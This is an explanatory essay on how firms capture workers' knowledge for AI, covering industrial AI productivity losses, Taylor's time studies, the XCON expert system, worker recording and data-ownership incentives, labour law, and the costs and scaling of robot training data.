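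The study also contains a much larger estimate, a 44% productivity loss, which applies only to factories on the margin of adopting AI. It is based on the managers' answers about barriers. Factories whose managers did not name a lack of AI expertise as a barrier used slightly more AI than the others, by 0.08 of a standard deviation, and were about 5% less productive. If AI caused all of that productivity difference, a full standard deviation of AI use would reduce productivity by 44%.

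This scaling multiplies any error by about 12. For example, the 12% of managers who named a lack of expertise may have been the ones who had seriously looked into AI, and they may have run better factories for other reasons. To check this, McElheran and colleagues looked at two groups in which naming a lack of expertise did not predict AI use: factories that make small batches to order, and firms with only one factory. It hardly predicted productivity in these groups either, which makes other explanations less likely. Still, the direction of the effect seems more trustworthy than its size.

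Firms that used AI in 2017 grew faster over the next four years. For each additional standard deviation of AI use, employment grew by 0.8% more and sales per worker by about 0.3% more, while employment across the whole sector fell by 1.5%. These comparisons include only firms that survived until 2021, so they probably somewhat overstate AI's benefits.

The firm's age made a large difference. The table applies the study's estimates to firms of three ages, each with AI use one standard deviation higher than other firms its age.

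| Age of firm | Difference in productivity change, 2012–2017 | Difference in growth of sales per worker, 2017–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | +3.0% | +1.1% |
| 25 years | −2.0% | +0.3% |
| 40 years | −3.4% | +0.1% |

On these estimates, firms younger than about 13 years had no early loss. The 25-year-old firm lost 2% and then gained 0.3% in four years, so at that pace it would need about 25 years to recover. The two columns measure productivity differently, and the gains could speed up, but the older firms had not recovered their losses by 2021. The study shows the fall in the J-curve more convincingly than the recovery.

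All of this AI came before the general-purpose models that appeared from late 2022. A factory that wanted to inspect parts automatically in 2017 usually had to collect many more examples than it would now, so the early losses from data work might be smaller today.

### How much of the loss comes from data

McElheran and colleagues did not measure what factories spent on capturing data, but some of their results give clues. The factories behind the 44% estimate were 60% less likely than average to be highly digitalised. The researchers infer that these factories had less or worse data to train AI on, which made their losses larger. But they were also 48% less likely to share a site with their firm's headquarters, so they may have had less help with reorganising.

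Comparing types of production gives similar evidence. Factories that make a few products in large volumes on a continuous line collect many similar examples, which suits AI. Their estimated loss in output per worker was 33%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, compared with 54% for all factories. Better data could explain the smaller estimate, but these factories may also have less to reorganise because they make the same thing every day.

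The evidence on reorganisation is more direct. Factories at least 25 years old had the largest productivity losses, and they also dropped useful management practices when they adopted AI. For instance, they stopped reviewing performance figures with shop-floor workers, and fewer of their workers knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues estimate that losing such practices reduces productivity by about 32%, and conclude that this explains roughly half of the 68% total loss at older factories.

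That fraction looks too high, because percentage losses compound. A factory that loses 32% of its productivity still has 68% left, and other causes would have to remove more than half of that to bring productivity down to 32% of its original level. Logarithms allow successive losses to be added, and by that measure the dropped practices explain about 35% of the total loss. An earlier version of the study, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), released in April, also put the share at roughly one-third. Capturing data could account for some of the other two-thirds, but so could cutting experienced workers, learning to use new robots and running trials on a working production line.

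Capture and reorganisation also overlap, because some of the practices that factories dropped were ways of collecting information. McElheran and colleagues describe earlier research at a car plant where workers wrote the problems they noticed on whiteboards, and managers used the notes to fix the line for everyone who did the same job. A factory that gives up a system like this when it installs AI loses information that its sensors may never have recorded.

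## Workers' knowledge: how it is recorded and whether workers agree

The whiteboards at the car plant worked because workers were willing to write on them. An employer can fit a sensor to a press at any time, but it usually needs some cooperation from workers to record their know-how. Workers may have good reasons not to share what they know, since the record could help someone else, or a machine, do their job.

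### Taylor's stopwatch

The American engineer Frederick Taylor began timing machine-shop workers in the 1880s. In *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), he told managers to find 10 or 15 people who were especially good at a job and list every movement they made. The managers should then time each movement with a stopwatch, drop the useless ones and combine the quickest into a single set of instructions that they could give to anyone.

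Taylor and colleagues ran at least 30,000 experiments over 26 years to work out how fast to run a metal-cutting lathe and how deep a cut to take. Taylor put the cost at $150,000 to $200,000. They reduced the results to a slide rule, which let an ordinary mechanic find the answer in under half a minute.

A stopwatch measures how long a movement takes but not why the worker chose it, and Polanyi later objected that the list of movements is never complete. Workers also learned to hide what they could do by working slowly, because employers often cut the price per piece when workers sped up. Taylor called this slow work "soldiering" and blamed the price cuts for much of it.

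Some workers openly refused to take part. In August 1911, moulders at the Watertown Arsenal, a US Army factory in Massachusetts, walked out after an engineer timed one of them. From 1915, Congress barred the army from spending money on stopwatch studies, and it kept renewing the ban into the 1940s.

### XCON and the knowledge acquisition bottleneck

In the 1970s, AI researchers began trying to record specialists' judgement as well as their movements by building expert systems, programs that apply "if this, then that" rules taken from specialists. A researcher known as a knowledge engineer would interview a specialist, write rules, run the program on a real case and ask the specialist what it got wrong. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, called knowledge acquisition the field's bottleneck, because a program was only as good as its rules and every rule came from these slow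 conversations.

XCON, originally called R1, is one of the best-documented expert systems. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used it to check computer orders. DEC let customers choose components, about 90 for a typical system, and orders often lacked an essential part. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built the program and described the work in detail (McDermott, in *The Formative Years*, 1981).

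McDermott spent several days at DEC, took home two manuals, and wrote about 250 rules in three months. The resulting program could handle simple orders, and McDermott guessed that it contained half the necessary knowledge. To find the rest, he ran harder orders through it and showed the results to DEC's experts. Each mistake an expert spotted reminded the expert of related cases, which led to several new rules. Five months later the program had about 750 rules, so the special cases had taken twice as many rules as the basic task.

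The program also needed a description of every component. DEC supported 420 components for this computer, and the first version covered fewer than 100. No single source at DEC held all the information, and much of it was on paper. Collecting eight to ten facts about each component took another three months of one person's time, or roughly ten minutes per fact.

DEC then had six experts check the program's work on 50 orders. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about one hour on each of the remaining 48. If all six took part throughout, this took about 350 hours of expert time. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. McDermott put the total effort up to this point at a little less than one person-year.

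Keeping the program up to date was harder. *R1 And Beyond* (Polit, 1984) describes the experience from inside DEC. The engineers who took over XCON had no experience with expert systems and needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain it themselves. By then it had about 1,000 rules, and it later grew to 2,500 as DEC changed its products. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. To train enough maintainers, DEC set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

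XCON still seems to have been a good investment. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a university lecture page, reports that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year. Those savings would have paid for a large maintenance team, so DEC was probably limited more by a shortage of trained people than by money.

XCON was also an unusually easy case. McDermott nearly started with an older DEC computer that had more than ten times as many components, and he thought DEC would probably never have adopted the program if he had. Experts could also judge XCON's answers from a diagram, which they could not do for a skill like flattening a bowed sheet of steel.

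### AI interviews, screen recordings and body cameras

AI systems can now do most of the knowledge engineer's work. They can read the manuals, ask the questions and write up the answers, and they can interview a thousand people at once. Employers can also record workers on the job, which takes less of the workers' time than an interview. The table compares these methods with the older ones.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it tends to lose |
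|---|---|---|---|
| Time study | An observer's timings of skilled workers | A standard series of movements | Reasons and unusual cases |
| Expert-system interviews | Experts' explanations and corrections | If-then rules | Cases that never came up, and later changes |
| AI-led interview | A worker's answers to questions | Written instructions for an AI agent | What the worker can't explain or forgets to mention |
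| Screen and keystroke recording | Clicks, typing and screenshots | A sequence of actions | Reasons, and anything that happens away from the computer |
| Body-worn camera | Video from the worker's viewpoint | Footage of hands and objects | Force, touch and reasons |

Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, used AI to interview 61 professionals in management, sales, marketing and human resources. Each participant dealt with a simulated problem, such as an employee's private complaint about a manager, and explained their reasoning in writing. A language model playing two coworkers then asked them what to do and why. The model turned all of this into a list of facts, procedures and conditions that an AI agent could use.

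The session was meant to take about an hour, and participants received $10. They made few corrections to the list, perhaps because it was accurate or because they didn't read it closely. The experiment measured willingness to share, not whether an agent with the list would handle the complaint well. Most of XCON's rules came from experts looking at wrong answers, and a single interview doesn't include that step.

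Recording the work itself avoids relying on workers' memory. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) reports that AI companies often ask a client for recordings of its best customer-service staff, so that a model can copy how they solve problems. Other software records an employee copying data between forms and then repeats the steps. But a recording of a clerk changing a delivery date does not include the phone call that prompted the change. *Automation’s appetite for human traces*, an essay by Oderinwale, says that experts who explain their choices afterwards leave things out, while a log of every keystroke contains so much irrelevant detail that the choices are hard to find.

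Combining observation with questions may work better than either alone. An AI system that had watched a press operator could ask, "Why did you turn that sheet over?", which is much easier to answer than "How do you do your job?"

### Who gets to decide once the knowledge is recorded

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's case for leaving decisions to the person on the spot, because it turns local knowledge into something a central owner can hold and lets the centre process much more of it.

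One of their examples is a chain of cafés. Each manager can put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes, but no contract can specify that effort exactly. How hard managers try therefore depends partly on what they would have left if they parted ways with headquarters. If the knowledge exists only in the manager's head, headquarters gains nothing by owning the ovens, because it can't use them well without the manager. It is better for the manager to own the café, since they will then put more effort into learning.

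If software can record what the manager knows, headquarters can own both the café and the knowledge, and can coordinate the cafés with each other. For a chain of two, central ownership is sure to produce more value if

$$\lambda>1+3\alpha$$

Here *λ* is how many times as valuable extra effort becomes when headquarters coordinates the cafés, and *α* is the share of that effort's value that a manager could realise without headquarters. If *α* is 0.2, coordination has to make effort more than 1.6 times as valuable.

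A larger chain has the further problem that headquarters may not be able to keep track of every café. If there are *N* cafés and it can handle information from *K* of them, the condition becomes

$$\lambda>\frac{N}{K}\left(1+\frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right)$$

With 100 cafés and the same *α*, *λ* has to exceed about 2.4 if headquarters can handle 50 cafés, but only 1.2 if it can handle all of them.

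Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to retailers that centralised decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system to tell each store when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. These decisions relied heavily on sales figures, which are much easier to record than a craft skill. The examples are therefore better evidence of what happens once knowledge is recorded than of how much knowledge can be recorded.

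Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to the paper, argues that knowledge could also move outwards. A franchise's headquarters has tacit knowledge too, such as how to handle marketing and supply chains, while the franchise manual already covers many local decisions. AI could give an independent café owner forecasting skills that only large chains used to have. Knowledge could move in both directions at once, and much may depend on who owns the recordings. In a factory, the owner is usually the employer or a software vendor.

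Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also warn that centralisation could weaken people's reasons to acquire skills. Their model deals less with whether a manager would hand over the knowledge.

### Why a worker might hold back

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a "Codifier's Curse": when experts solve problems on a system that records them, their solutions become capital that makes their own work cheaper to automate. Cullen and colleagues model how workers would respond. In their model, a worker's pay in the second of two periods is

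$$w_2=\gamma\,\max(\theta-A,\;0)$$

where *θ* is what the worker produces and *A* is what the firm could produce without the worker, using an AI system trained on the first period's recordings. The worker's bargaining power, *γ*, is the share of the difference that the worker gets.

Suppose the press operator produces $100,000 of value a year and gets half of what the factory would lose without him. With no AI system, he earns $50,000 a year. If he shares everything he knows in the first year, the system could produce $60,000 without him in the second, and his pay would fall to $20,000. If he hides his best tricks, the system could produce only $10,000 without him, and he would earn $45,000 that year. Hiding them takes effort he values at $5,000 and lowers the factory's output by $15,000 in the first year. The table assumes he and the factory have already agreed on his first-year pay.

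| Over two years | Operator gets | Factory gets |
|---|---|---|
| No recording | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Recording, and he shares everything | $70,000 | $130,000 |
| Recording, and he holds back | $90,000 | $90,000 |

Once the factory starts recording, the operator does better by holding back, and both sides end up worse off than if recording had never started. Cullen and colleagues show that this can also happen in their model, and that a firm might therefore gain by promising not to train AI on its workers' data.

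### Contracts that could change this

In this example, a $30,000 bonus for sharing would leave both the operator and the factory better off than if he held back. But the factory doesn't know what he knows, so he could take the bonus and still keep his best tricks to himself. A payment that depended on how well the AI system performed would give him more reason to be honest.

The factory could also guarantee his second-year pay. If he were sure of getting $50,000, holding back would cost him $5,000 and gain him nothing. But the guarantee would be hard to believe, because employers can rarely commit to future pay. A multi-year contract or a union agreement would be more convincing than a manager's promise.

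Another option is to let workers own the data about their work and sell it. Cullen and colleagues find that this removes workers' reason to hold back but may still leave them worse off. If two operators know the same tricks, the factory needs only one of them to sell. It can tell each that it will buy from the other, and the price falls towards zero. If the operators own the data jointly, the factory gets nothing unless it reaches a deal with both. In the model, joint ownership leaves workers and the firm better off than they would be without AI, although it leaves out disagreements among the workers.

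Cullen and colleagues tested whether workers would withhold knowledge by showing each of 1,039 full-time American workers one of two short videos about AI at work. Only one video explained that AI systems can learn from recordings of employees. Workers who saw it scored 35% higher than the others on an index of unwillingness to share what they knew with their employer.

The video had a much smaller effect on a real decision. It reduced participants' agreement to release their survey answers for training AI by only about 3%, and the result was barely statistically significant. Many people may object to sharing in principle but agree when asked. The most popular policy among those who had seen the video was individual ownership, which 70% liked, even though it is the one that can backfire in the model.

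Song and colleagues also found that most people were willing to share their knowledge. They randomly assigned participants to be told that either AI systems or human professionals would reuse it. In the AI group, 23 of 30 agreed to share, compared with 30 of 31 in the human group. The sample was small, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A firm that wants general advice on handling complaints can lose a quarter of its contributors with little harm, but a single refusal matters a lot if that person is the only one who knows how to run an old press.

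In *Creating AI Coworkers*, Cullen and Perez-Truglia (2026) are studying whether better terms would make workers more willing to share their knowledge. A large consulting firm invited about 5,000 employees to train AI agents on what they know. It offered half the teams recognition, better promotion prospects and intellectual property they could take with them if they left. The trial is due to end in July 2027. The Hamilton Project, an economic policy group, proposed in 2026 that the law discourage "expertise theft" by supporting workers' ownership of their capabilities.

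### Cameras in an Indian textile factory

In April 2026, a video of Indian textile workers wearing head-mounted cameras went viral. News channels warned that the workers were training robots to take their jobs. In October, NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) reported from a factory in Karur, in southern India, where men were handing out GoPro cameras and smart glasses.

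One of the workers, Shoba Kirubakaran, had been at the factory for ten years and was packing aprons into plastic wrapping. It was the third time someone had told her to wear a camera. She learned from NPR's reporter that the footage would train robots. "Nobody told me anything about it," she said.

Kirubakaran earns $90 a month for working six days a week, from about nine to six, or less than 40 cents an hour. Doubling her pay while she wore the camera would cost very little. Some workers in India get hourly pay for recording, NPR reports, but many others apparently get neither payment nor an explanation. Astha Kapoor of the Aapti Institute, which studies technology's effects on people, called this exploitation.

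Kirubakaran may not lose her job to a robot soon. One household robot sells for $20,000, more than 18 years of her pay. The head of Objectways, a company in Karur that collects and sells such footage, also expects robots to cost more than Indian workers. He says his Indian clients want robots for jobs they can't fill, such as tapping rubber trees, and for physically gruelling ones, such as removing the stems from chillies. Since the footage can go anywhere, it might first affect packers in countries with higher wages, who will have had no say in the recording either.

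### Meta's recording of its office staff

Meta met more organised resistance after it told its American staff in April 2026 that it would record their mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and screens to train AI agents to use computers. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) reports that when an employee asked about opting out, the chief technology officer replied that there was no such option on a work laptop. Meta also announced that month that it would cut about 10% of its workforce, which probably increased the resistance.

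More than 1,500 Meta employees signed a petition against the recording of their keystrokes and mouse movements. By early June, Meta was letting staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). Later that month, it paused the whole programme because it had left sensitive data exposed (Stan, 2026, *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*). In September, Business Standard described the programme as suspended (2026, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*).

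Meta had the computers, software and legal freedom to record, but it stopped recording within about two months. Workers' objections and the security failure both played a part, and the public record doesn't show which mattered more. Even if every employee had agreed, the company would have had to protect the data, because a log of everything people type can include passwords and private messages.

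### What the law allows

American employers are fairly free to collect data about their employees' work. Cullen and colleagues explain that US law generally gives employees no explicit rights over this data, and that state privacy laws often exclude it. They cite a 2024 survey in which about 90% of American firms monitored their workers in some way. Of the firms that collected data through monitoring, 90% did not let workers opt out. Unions can win stronger terms. In 2023, the Screen Actors Guild secured a contract that bars studios from using film recordings to train AI avatars without the actor's consent.

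European law is stricter. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an employer usually can't rely on a worker's consent, because regulators doubt that someone who depends on a job is free to refuse. The employer has to find another legal ground, tell workers why it is collecting the data and take no more than it needs. If it installed cameras for safety, it may need a new justification before it uses the footage to train a robot.

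Courts and regulators have placed similar limits on other employers that used Meta's methods. In 2017, Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled that an employer could not use a keystroke logger's records to dismiss a web developer, because it had no concrete reason to suspect him when it installed the logger. In December 2024, France's privacy regulator fined a property company €40,000, partly for using software that took regular screenshots of employees' computers and measured periods of inactivity.

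German employers may also need the agreement of a works council, which employees elect to represent them. The council has a say over any technical device that could monitor staff, which would include most cameras and logging software. If the two sides can't agree, an arbitration board decides. The process can delay a project by months, but it also lets workers negotiate jointly over their data, much as Cullen and colleagues recommend.

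India's 2023 data protection law lets employers process personal data without consent for employment purposes. Selling footage of a worker's hands to a robot developer seems hard to justify as an employment purpose. However, when the government published the detailed rules in November 2025, it gave companies 18 months to comply with most of them.

Strict rules in one country need not slow the recording of general skills, since a developer can film people folding towels wherever the law and wages suit it. But local knowledge has to be recorded where it is used. Footage from Karur won't show how a particular factory in Stuttgart deals with its bowed steel, so anyone who wants to record that has to follow German rules.

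### What workers can gain

Recording can also help the people who do the work. In a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents, an AI assistant trained on past conversations helped them solve about 15% more problems an hour, with the largest gains among less experienced staff. In a factory, a new press operator could watch a recording of an experienced colleague handling a difficult sheet of metal, and spoil fewer brackets while learning.

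Video can also show that people keep reaching too close to a moving part, which an accident log would reveal only after someone got hurt. Workers have good reason to want this recording if managers use it to redesign the machine, but less if managers also use it to punish people for being slow. A firm that rules out using footage to punish slow work may therefore find it easier to get workers to agree to recording for safety.

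The case for recording is strongest when an expert is about to retire. An operator who is leaving at the end of the year has no future pay to protect, so in the earlier example he would lose $5,000 by holding back and gain nothing. He may also be glad to see his knowledge last. But if the factory waits until his final month, it will get his explanations without his corrections, and corrections supplied most of XCON's rules. The factory would do better to start a year earlier, guarantee his pay until he leaves, and have him correct the system's mistakes as he sees them.

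## Training data for robots: what an hour costs and how much is needed

A video of the retiring press operator could help train both a new employee and a robot, but the robot would learn less from it. The employee already knows how to grip and lift a sheet of steel. The robot has to learn which commands to send to its motors, and a video of a person doesn't include them.

Developers of language models could start with books, code and web pages that people had already written for other purposes, as Nie, Liu and Wang (2026) point out in *Teach and Grow*. A record of what a robot saw, did and caused does not exist until someone runs a robot or a simulator. *Physical AI* (2026), an October survey from Shanghai AI Laboratory, cites an estimate by the roboticist Ken Goldberg that in 2025 the largest collections from robots under human control amounted to about a year of experience, while a person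 would need about 100,000 years to read and view what developers feed to models that handle text and images. One company now reportedly has more than 500,000 hours (about 57 years) of recordings from wearable devices.

### What an hour costs

The survey arranges physical data in a pyramid. The top level is data recorded from the robot that will do the job while a person steers it. Data at lower levels are cheaper and more plentiful but contain less information about how the robot should move. The survey places simulation beside the pyramid because it provides exact commands at low cost but calculates their effects rather than measuring them.

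The prices in the table come from three other sources. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026) gives industry estimates for China. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* ("For 10 yuan an hour, she sold herself to robots"; Yi, 2026) reports Chinese market prices. *PyRUA-DataFarm* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calculates a North American price and the cost of its own simulated data. The table converts yuan at 6.84 to the dollar.

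| Source | What it records | What is missing | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot itself, steered by a person | Camera views, commands, movements and results | The feel of the object in a human hand | $73–146 in China, about $290 in North America for labour alone |
| Handheld grippers and gloves | The path of the hand or gripper, close-up video, sometimes touch | The robot arm's joints and how they respond | $15–44 in China |
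| Head-mounted cameras | Hands, objects and the order of steps | Commands and forces | $15–29 in China, before most preparation |
| Simulation | Exact commands and movements of a simulated robot | Proof that real objects behave the same way | $81–107 |
| Web pages, pictures and video | What objects are and how people use them | Robot commands and measured forces | No capture cost |

Steering a robot by remote control, or teleoperation, is slow. In Zhang and colleagues' sessions, operators spent 36 to 65 seconds on each demonstration, including resetting the objects, to get 11 to 28 seconds of data. At the assumed wage of $40 an hour, that is roughly $90 to $130 of operator time per hour of data. The rest of the $290 depends on further assumptions, and the full range is $190 to $520. These figures exclude the cost of the robot. According to *Physical AI*, a complete two-armed research system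 costs about $20,000.

A handheld gripper costs a few hundred dollars and records demonstrations without a robot. Three people using one design, UMI, recorded 1,400 demonstrations at 30 locations in a combined 12 hours of work. Its fingers match the robot's, so the grip transfers directly, but someone still has to check that the robot's arm can reach wherever the person's did. Gloves record demonstrations for robot hands with several fingers. Pei reports that the developers of Liber-0, a model for controlling robots, say 10,000 hours of glove recordings trained it better than 2 million hours of web video.

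Video from a head-mounted camera is the easiest to collect on a large scale. Yi reports that a Chinese clothing factory pays its sewing workers an extra 10 yuan ($1.50) an hour to wear a camera. Like the packer in NPR's report, they know little about where the footage goes. Yi also tried a platform that pays the public 20 yuan for each hour of video it accepts, plus bonuses. Yi wiped tables for half an hour, and the platform accepted just over 20 minutes of the video. This earned less than 10 yuan, about half of what the camera costs to rent for a day.

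People recording their own hands also produce more data per hour of work than people teleoperating robots. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) found that teleoperation, which took two people, yielded 14 minutes of data per person-hour, while filming a person yielded 45 minutes. People also finish each task faster with their own hands, so the difference in the number of demonstrations was even larger, with 38 from teleoperation and 214 from filming.

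However, this footage needs processing before a robot can use it. An industry expert quoted in EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* put the cost of preparation at 500 to 700 yuan an hour, compared with about 100 yuan for filming. Such data sell for only 100 to 300 yuan an hour, so vendors at those prices are probably doing much less preparation. *EgoMirror* (2026) describes software that converts human video into robot demonstrations for about 68 cents per 20 seconds, or $122 an hour. The person's time accounts for only 10 of the 68 cents.

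Data that a robot can use directly cost about the same across very different sources: $117 for the teleoperation quote that Zhang and colleagues received in China, $122 for converted video, $88 to $117 for video prepared at the expert's rates, and $107 for the first hour of simulated data. Raw video is cheap mainly because its price excludes the expensive step of converting it into data a robot can use. Conversion may become cheaper, since much of it is computing. *HumanScale* (2026) describes it as a one-time cost that developers can automate, whereas teleoperation needs an operator for every new hour.

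### Simulated demonstrations

Zhang and colleagues' system, DataFarm, starts with a description of the task and one short recording of the real robot in its workplace. An AI coding agent rebuilds the scene in a simulator and writes a program that performs the task. A separate agent writes the test for success, which the first agent cannot see, so it cannot tailor its program to pass. A video model then makes the simulator's plain images look like real camera footage without changing the movements.

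Setting up a task costs $21 on average, plus $5 for instructions to the video model, and each demonstration then costs 80 cents. The average cost in dollars of each of *N* demonstrations is

$$\bar c(N)=\frac{21+5}{N}+0.80$$

which is $1.06 for 100 demonstrations and 83 cents for 1,000. The 80 cents depends on Zhang and colleagues running their own copy of the video model. At the published price of a commercial one, rendering a single demonstration would cost $12 to $63.

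They tested the data on a real two-armed robot with five tasks, including folding a towel and putting a block in a drawer. Policies (the software that turns camera images into movements) trained on 100 simulated demonstrations per task succeeded in 93 of 100 trials, compared with 84 for policies trained on the same number of teleoperated demonstrations. With ordinary simulator images in random colours and textures, the figure was 26, so most of the success with simulated data depended on realistic images.

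The method works only if the simulator gets the physics right. A short video does not show an object's weight or friction, so DataFarm varies these at random, which may not be enough when success depends on them. *Physical AI* describes a study of robots pushing objects in which simulated data raised success two- to sevenfold when real data were scarce, but the gains levelled off unless the researchers also added real data. In another study, matching 200 real demonstrations took just under 1,600 simulated ones. Simulation can still make up for this with quantity, since Nvidia generated the equivalent of 6,500 hours of demonstrations in 11 hours.

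### What ten times as much data buys

*EgoScale* (2026) trained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of head-camera video and measured how well they predicted human hand movements. The error fell by nearly the same amount each time the data increased by a given multiple, and models with lower error also performed better on a real robot. Pei reports that task completion rose from 30% with 1,000 hours to 71% with 20,000.

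If completion also rises by equal steps for equal multiples, these two results imply

$$\text{completion}\approx 0.30+0.315\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{D}{1{,}000}\right)$$

where *D* is the number of hours. Ten times as much video then adds about 32 percentage points. The table prices the video at $22 an hour, the middle of Pei's range for filming, and at $117, which is both the Chinese quote for teleoperation and the expert's upper estimate for prepared video.

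| Hours of video | Task completion | Cost at $22 an hour | Cost at $117 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 39% | $44,000 | $234,000 |
| 20,000 | 71% | $440,000 | $2.3 million |
| 200,000 | Over 100% | $4.4 million | $23 million |

The last row is impossible, so the gains must slow down somewhere above 20,000 hours. After training on the video, the model also needed closely matched data, about 50 hours of people and four hours of the robot. At the North American price, four hours of robot data cost less than $1,200, compared with $440,000 for 20,000 hours of video.

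Gains can stop much earlier when all the data come from one task. In *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026), a robot folded clothes successfully 34% of the time after 30 hours of demonstrations, 84% after 120 hours and 82% after 160 hours. The remaining failures began when the robot got itself into situations that the human demonstrators had never needed to show.

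*Physical AI* sets out the theory behind this. Suppose a task takes *T* steps, and a policy errs with probability *ε* at each step in situations the demonstrations cover. In the worst case, the gap between its performance and the demonstrator's grows in proportion to *T*²*ε*, because one early error can spoil every later step. If people also show the robot what to do in the situations it reaches by itself, the gap grows only in proportion to *Tε*, as long as its errors are recoverable. Doubling the task's length then doubles the gap instead of quadrupling it. An hour of corrections can therefore be worth more than another hour of perfect folding demonstrations, but people can record corrections only once a robot is attempting the task and making mistakes.

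Precise work needs far more data. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) tested simulated tasks such as inserting a peg into a hole, and found that the number of demonstrations *N* needed for a given success rate fits

$$\log N=\frac{m}{P-c}+n$$

Here *P* is the largest error the task allows, *c* is the smallest error the system can reach with any amount of data, and *m* and *n* are constants. If *c* is 1 mm, and a robot needs 100 demonstrations to place a bracket within 5 mm and 1,000 to place it within 3 mm, the formula gives 100,000 demonstrations for 2 mm. The limit *c* depends on the equipment as well as the data, and adding a camera at the robot's wrist lowers it. A factory that needs 2 mm might therefore do better to buy the camera than to collect more demonstrations.

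Variety usually helps more than repetition. *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026) found that success at stacking cups levelled off as demonstrations increased in a fixed set of simulated scenes, but kept improving when the same number of demonstrations covered more scenes. When Liber-0's developers raised the number of people making glove demonstrations from one to 100, while keeping the number of demonstrations fixed, the robot's score rose from 12.7 to 40.1. Variety also has diminishing returns, as *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) found that each additional object in the training data helped less than the one before. Hours are therefore a poor measure of a dataset. The robotics researcher Li Zhongyu told Yi's publication that the same video repeated 100,000 times might add up to 100,000 hours but would contain hardly any more useful information than a single copy.

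### The largest datasets

The biggest collections are now recordings of people. The American company Generalist grew its collection from about 270,000 hours to more than 500,000, according to press reports cited by Pei. *HumanScale* draws on HumanNet, which has a million hours of human activity. Memories.ai, a start-up that pays gig workers to film themselves, says it recorded more than a million hours in its platform's first month and aims for 10 million by March 2027 (Shao, 2026, *In the Race for Robot Training Data*). The Chinese retailer JD.com also aims to collect 10 million hours within two years from as many as 600,000 people.

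At the Chinese price for portable recordings, 10 million hours would cost about $150 million to $440 million. That is a lot for a start-up but not for a large technology company. Collecting the recordings need not take long, because many people can record at once.

Recordings of actual robots are much scarcer. AgiBot World, one of the largest public datasets, has 2,976 hours from 100 robots. DROID, another of the largest, has 350 hours, which took 50 people at 13 institutions a year to produce.

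Larger datasets have improved robots' performance, but the published results often do not show that a robot can do a whole job somewhere new. Nvidia trained its GR00T 2 model, released in November 2026, on more than 400,000 hours of head-camera video and some robot data. Yi reports that adding the video raised average progress on 72 tasks from 50% to 70%. Progress includes credit for partly completed tasks, so the full completion rate was below 70%. Generalist's published results from its first 270,000 hours measure how well its models predict movements on the company's own tasks, not how often a robot succeeds.

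Some smaller datasets have been tested more clearly in unfamiliar places. *Physical AI* describes a study in which four people with handheld grippers collected enough varied data in one afternoon for a robot to succeed about 90% of the time on two tasks, in new rooms with new objects. DexWild combined robot data with 9,290 glove demonstrations from 93 environments and reached a 68.5% success rate in environments it had not seen, about four times the rate with robot data alone. The π0.5 model, from the company Physical Intelligence, could control wheeled robots with arms in homes that were new to it, although 97.6% of the examples in its first training phase came from other kinds of robots and from the web.

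Human recordings can also teach a robot tasks for which it has no robot data. Liber-0's average progress on such tasks rose from 2.2 to 47.5 points out of 100 when its developers added glove recordings, but a robot that gets halfway through a job still needs someone to finish it.

### Robots that collect data by themselves

A robot can collect training data by practising without an operator. In 2018, Google researchers published QT-Opt, a system that learned from more than 580,000 grasp attempts how to pick up objects. The attempts took about 800 robot-hours, and the system succeeded in 96% of attempts with objects it had not seen. *Real2Sem2Real* (2026) puts the human time for a teleoperated demonstration at about 48 seconds, including the reset. At that rate, 580,000 demonstrations would take a person about 7,700 hours.

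Grasping suits this method because the robot can tell whether it is holding something, and can start again by dropping the object back into the bin. Few other jobs are as easy to check and reset. After folding a towel, a robot has to judge whether the edges line up and then shake the towel out for the next attempt. Each attempt at stamping a bracket uses up a piece of flat steel, and someone has to measure the result.

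Letting a robot collect data unattended removes the operator but adds engineering work for every new task. A study cited in *Physical AI* found that the major costs included equipping the workspace, resetting objects, detecting success and keeping conditions stable. For some tasks, a few human demonstrations helped more than a large number of the robot's own attempts.

Better AI should help judge whether a robot has succeeded, because a model that understands images can often tell whether a towel is neatly folded. It helps less with resetting the task for the next attempt, which may be as hard as the task itself. A compromise is to let robots work and have people step in only when something goes wrong. In one such system, a single robot took 174 minutes to reach 80% success, while four robots sharing what they learned took 72 minutes, which is 2.4 times as fast.

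### Why self-driving cars have an easier time

A car with sensors collects training data while taking someone where they want to go. It records the driver's steering and braking, and how the car responds, on the same machine that the software will later control. *Physical AI* describes a study that used 500,000 hours of driving to train models that predict traffic and plan a car's path. The models' predictions and their driving in tests both improved with more computing power.

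Collecting 500,000 hours of data by teleoperation would cost $58 million at the Chinese price and $145 million at the North American price. For a vehicle fleet already on the road, the extra cost of collecting data is mostly sensors, storage and processing. But much of the driving is routine, so the number of hours overstates how much a model can learn from the data.

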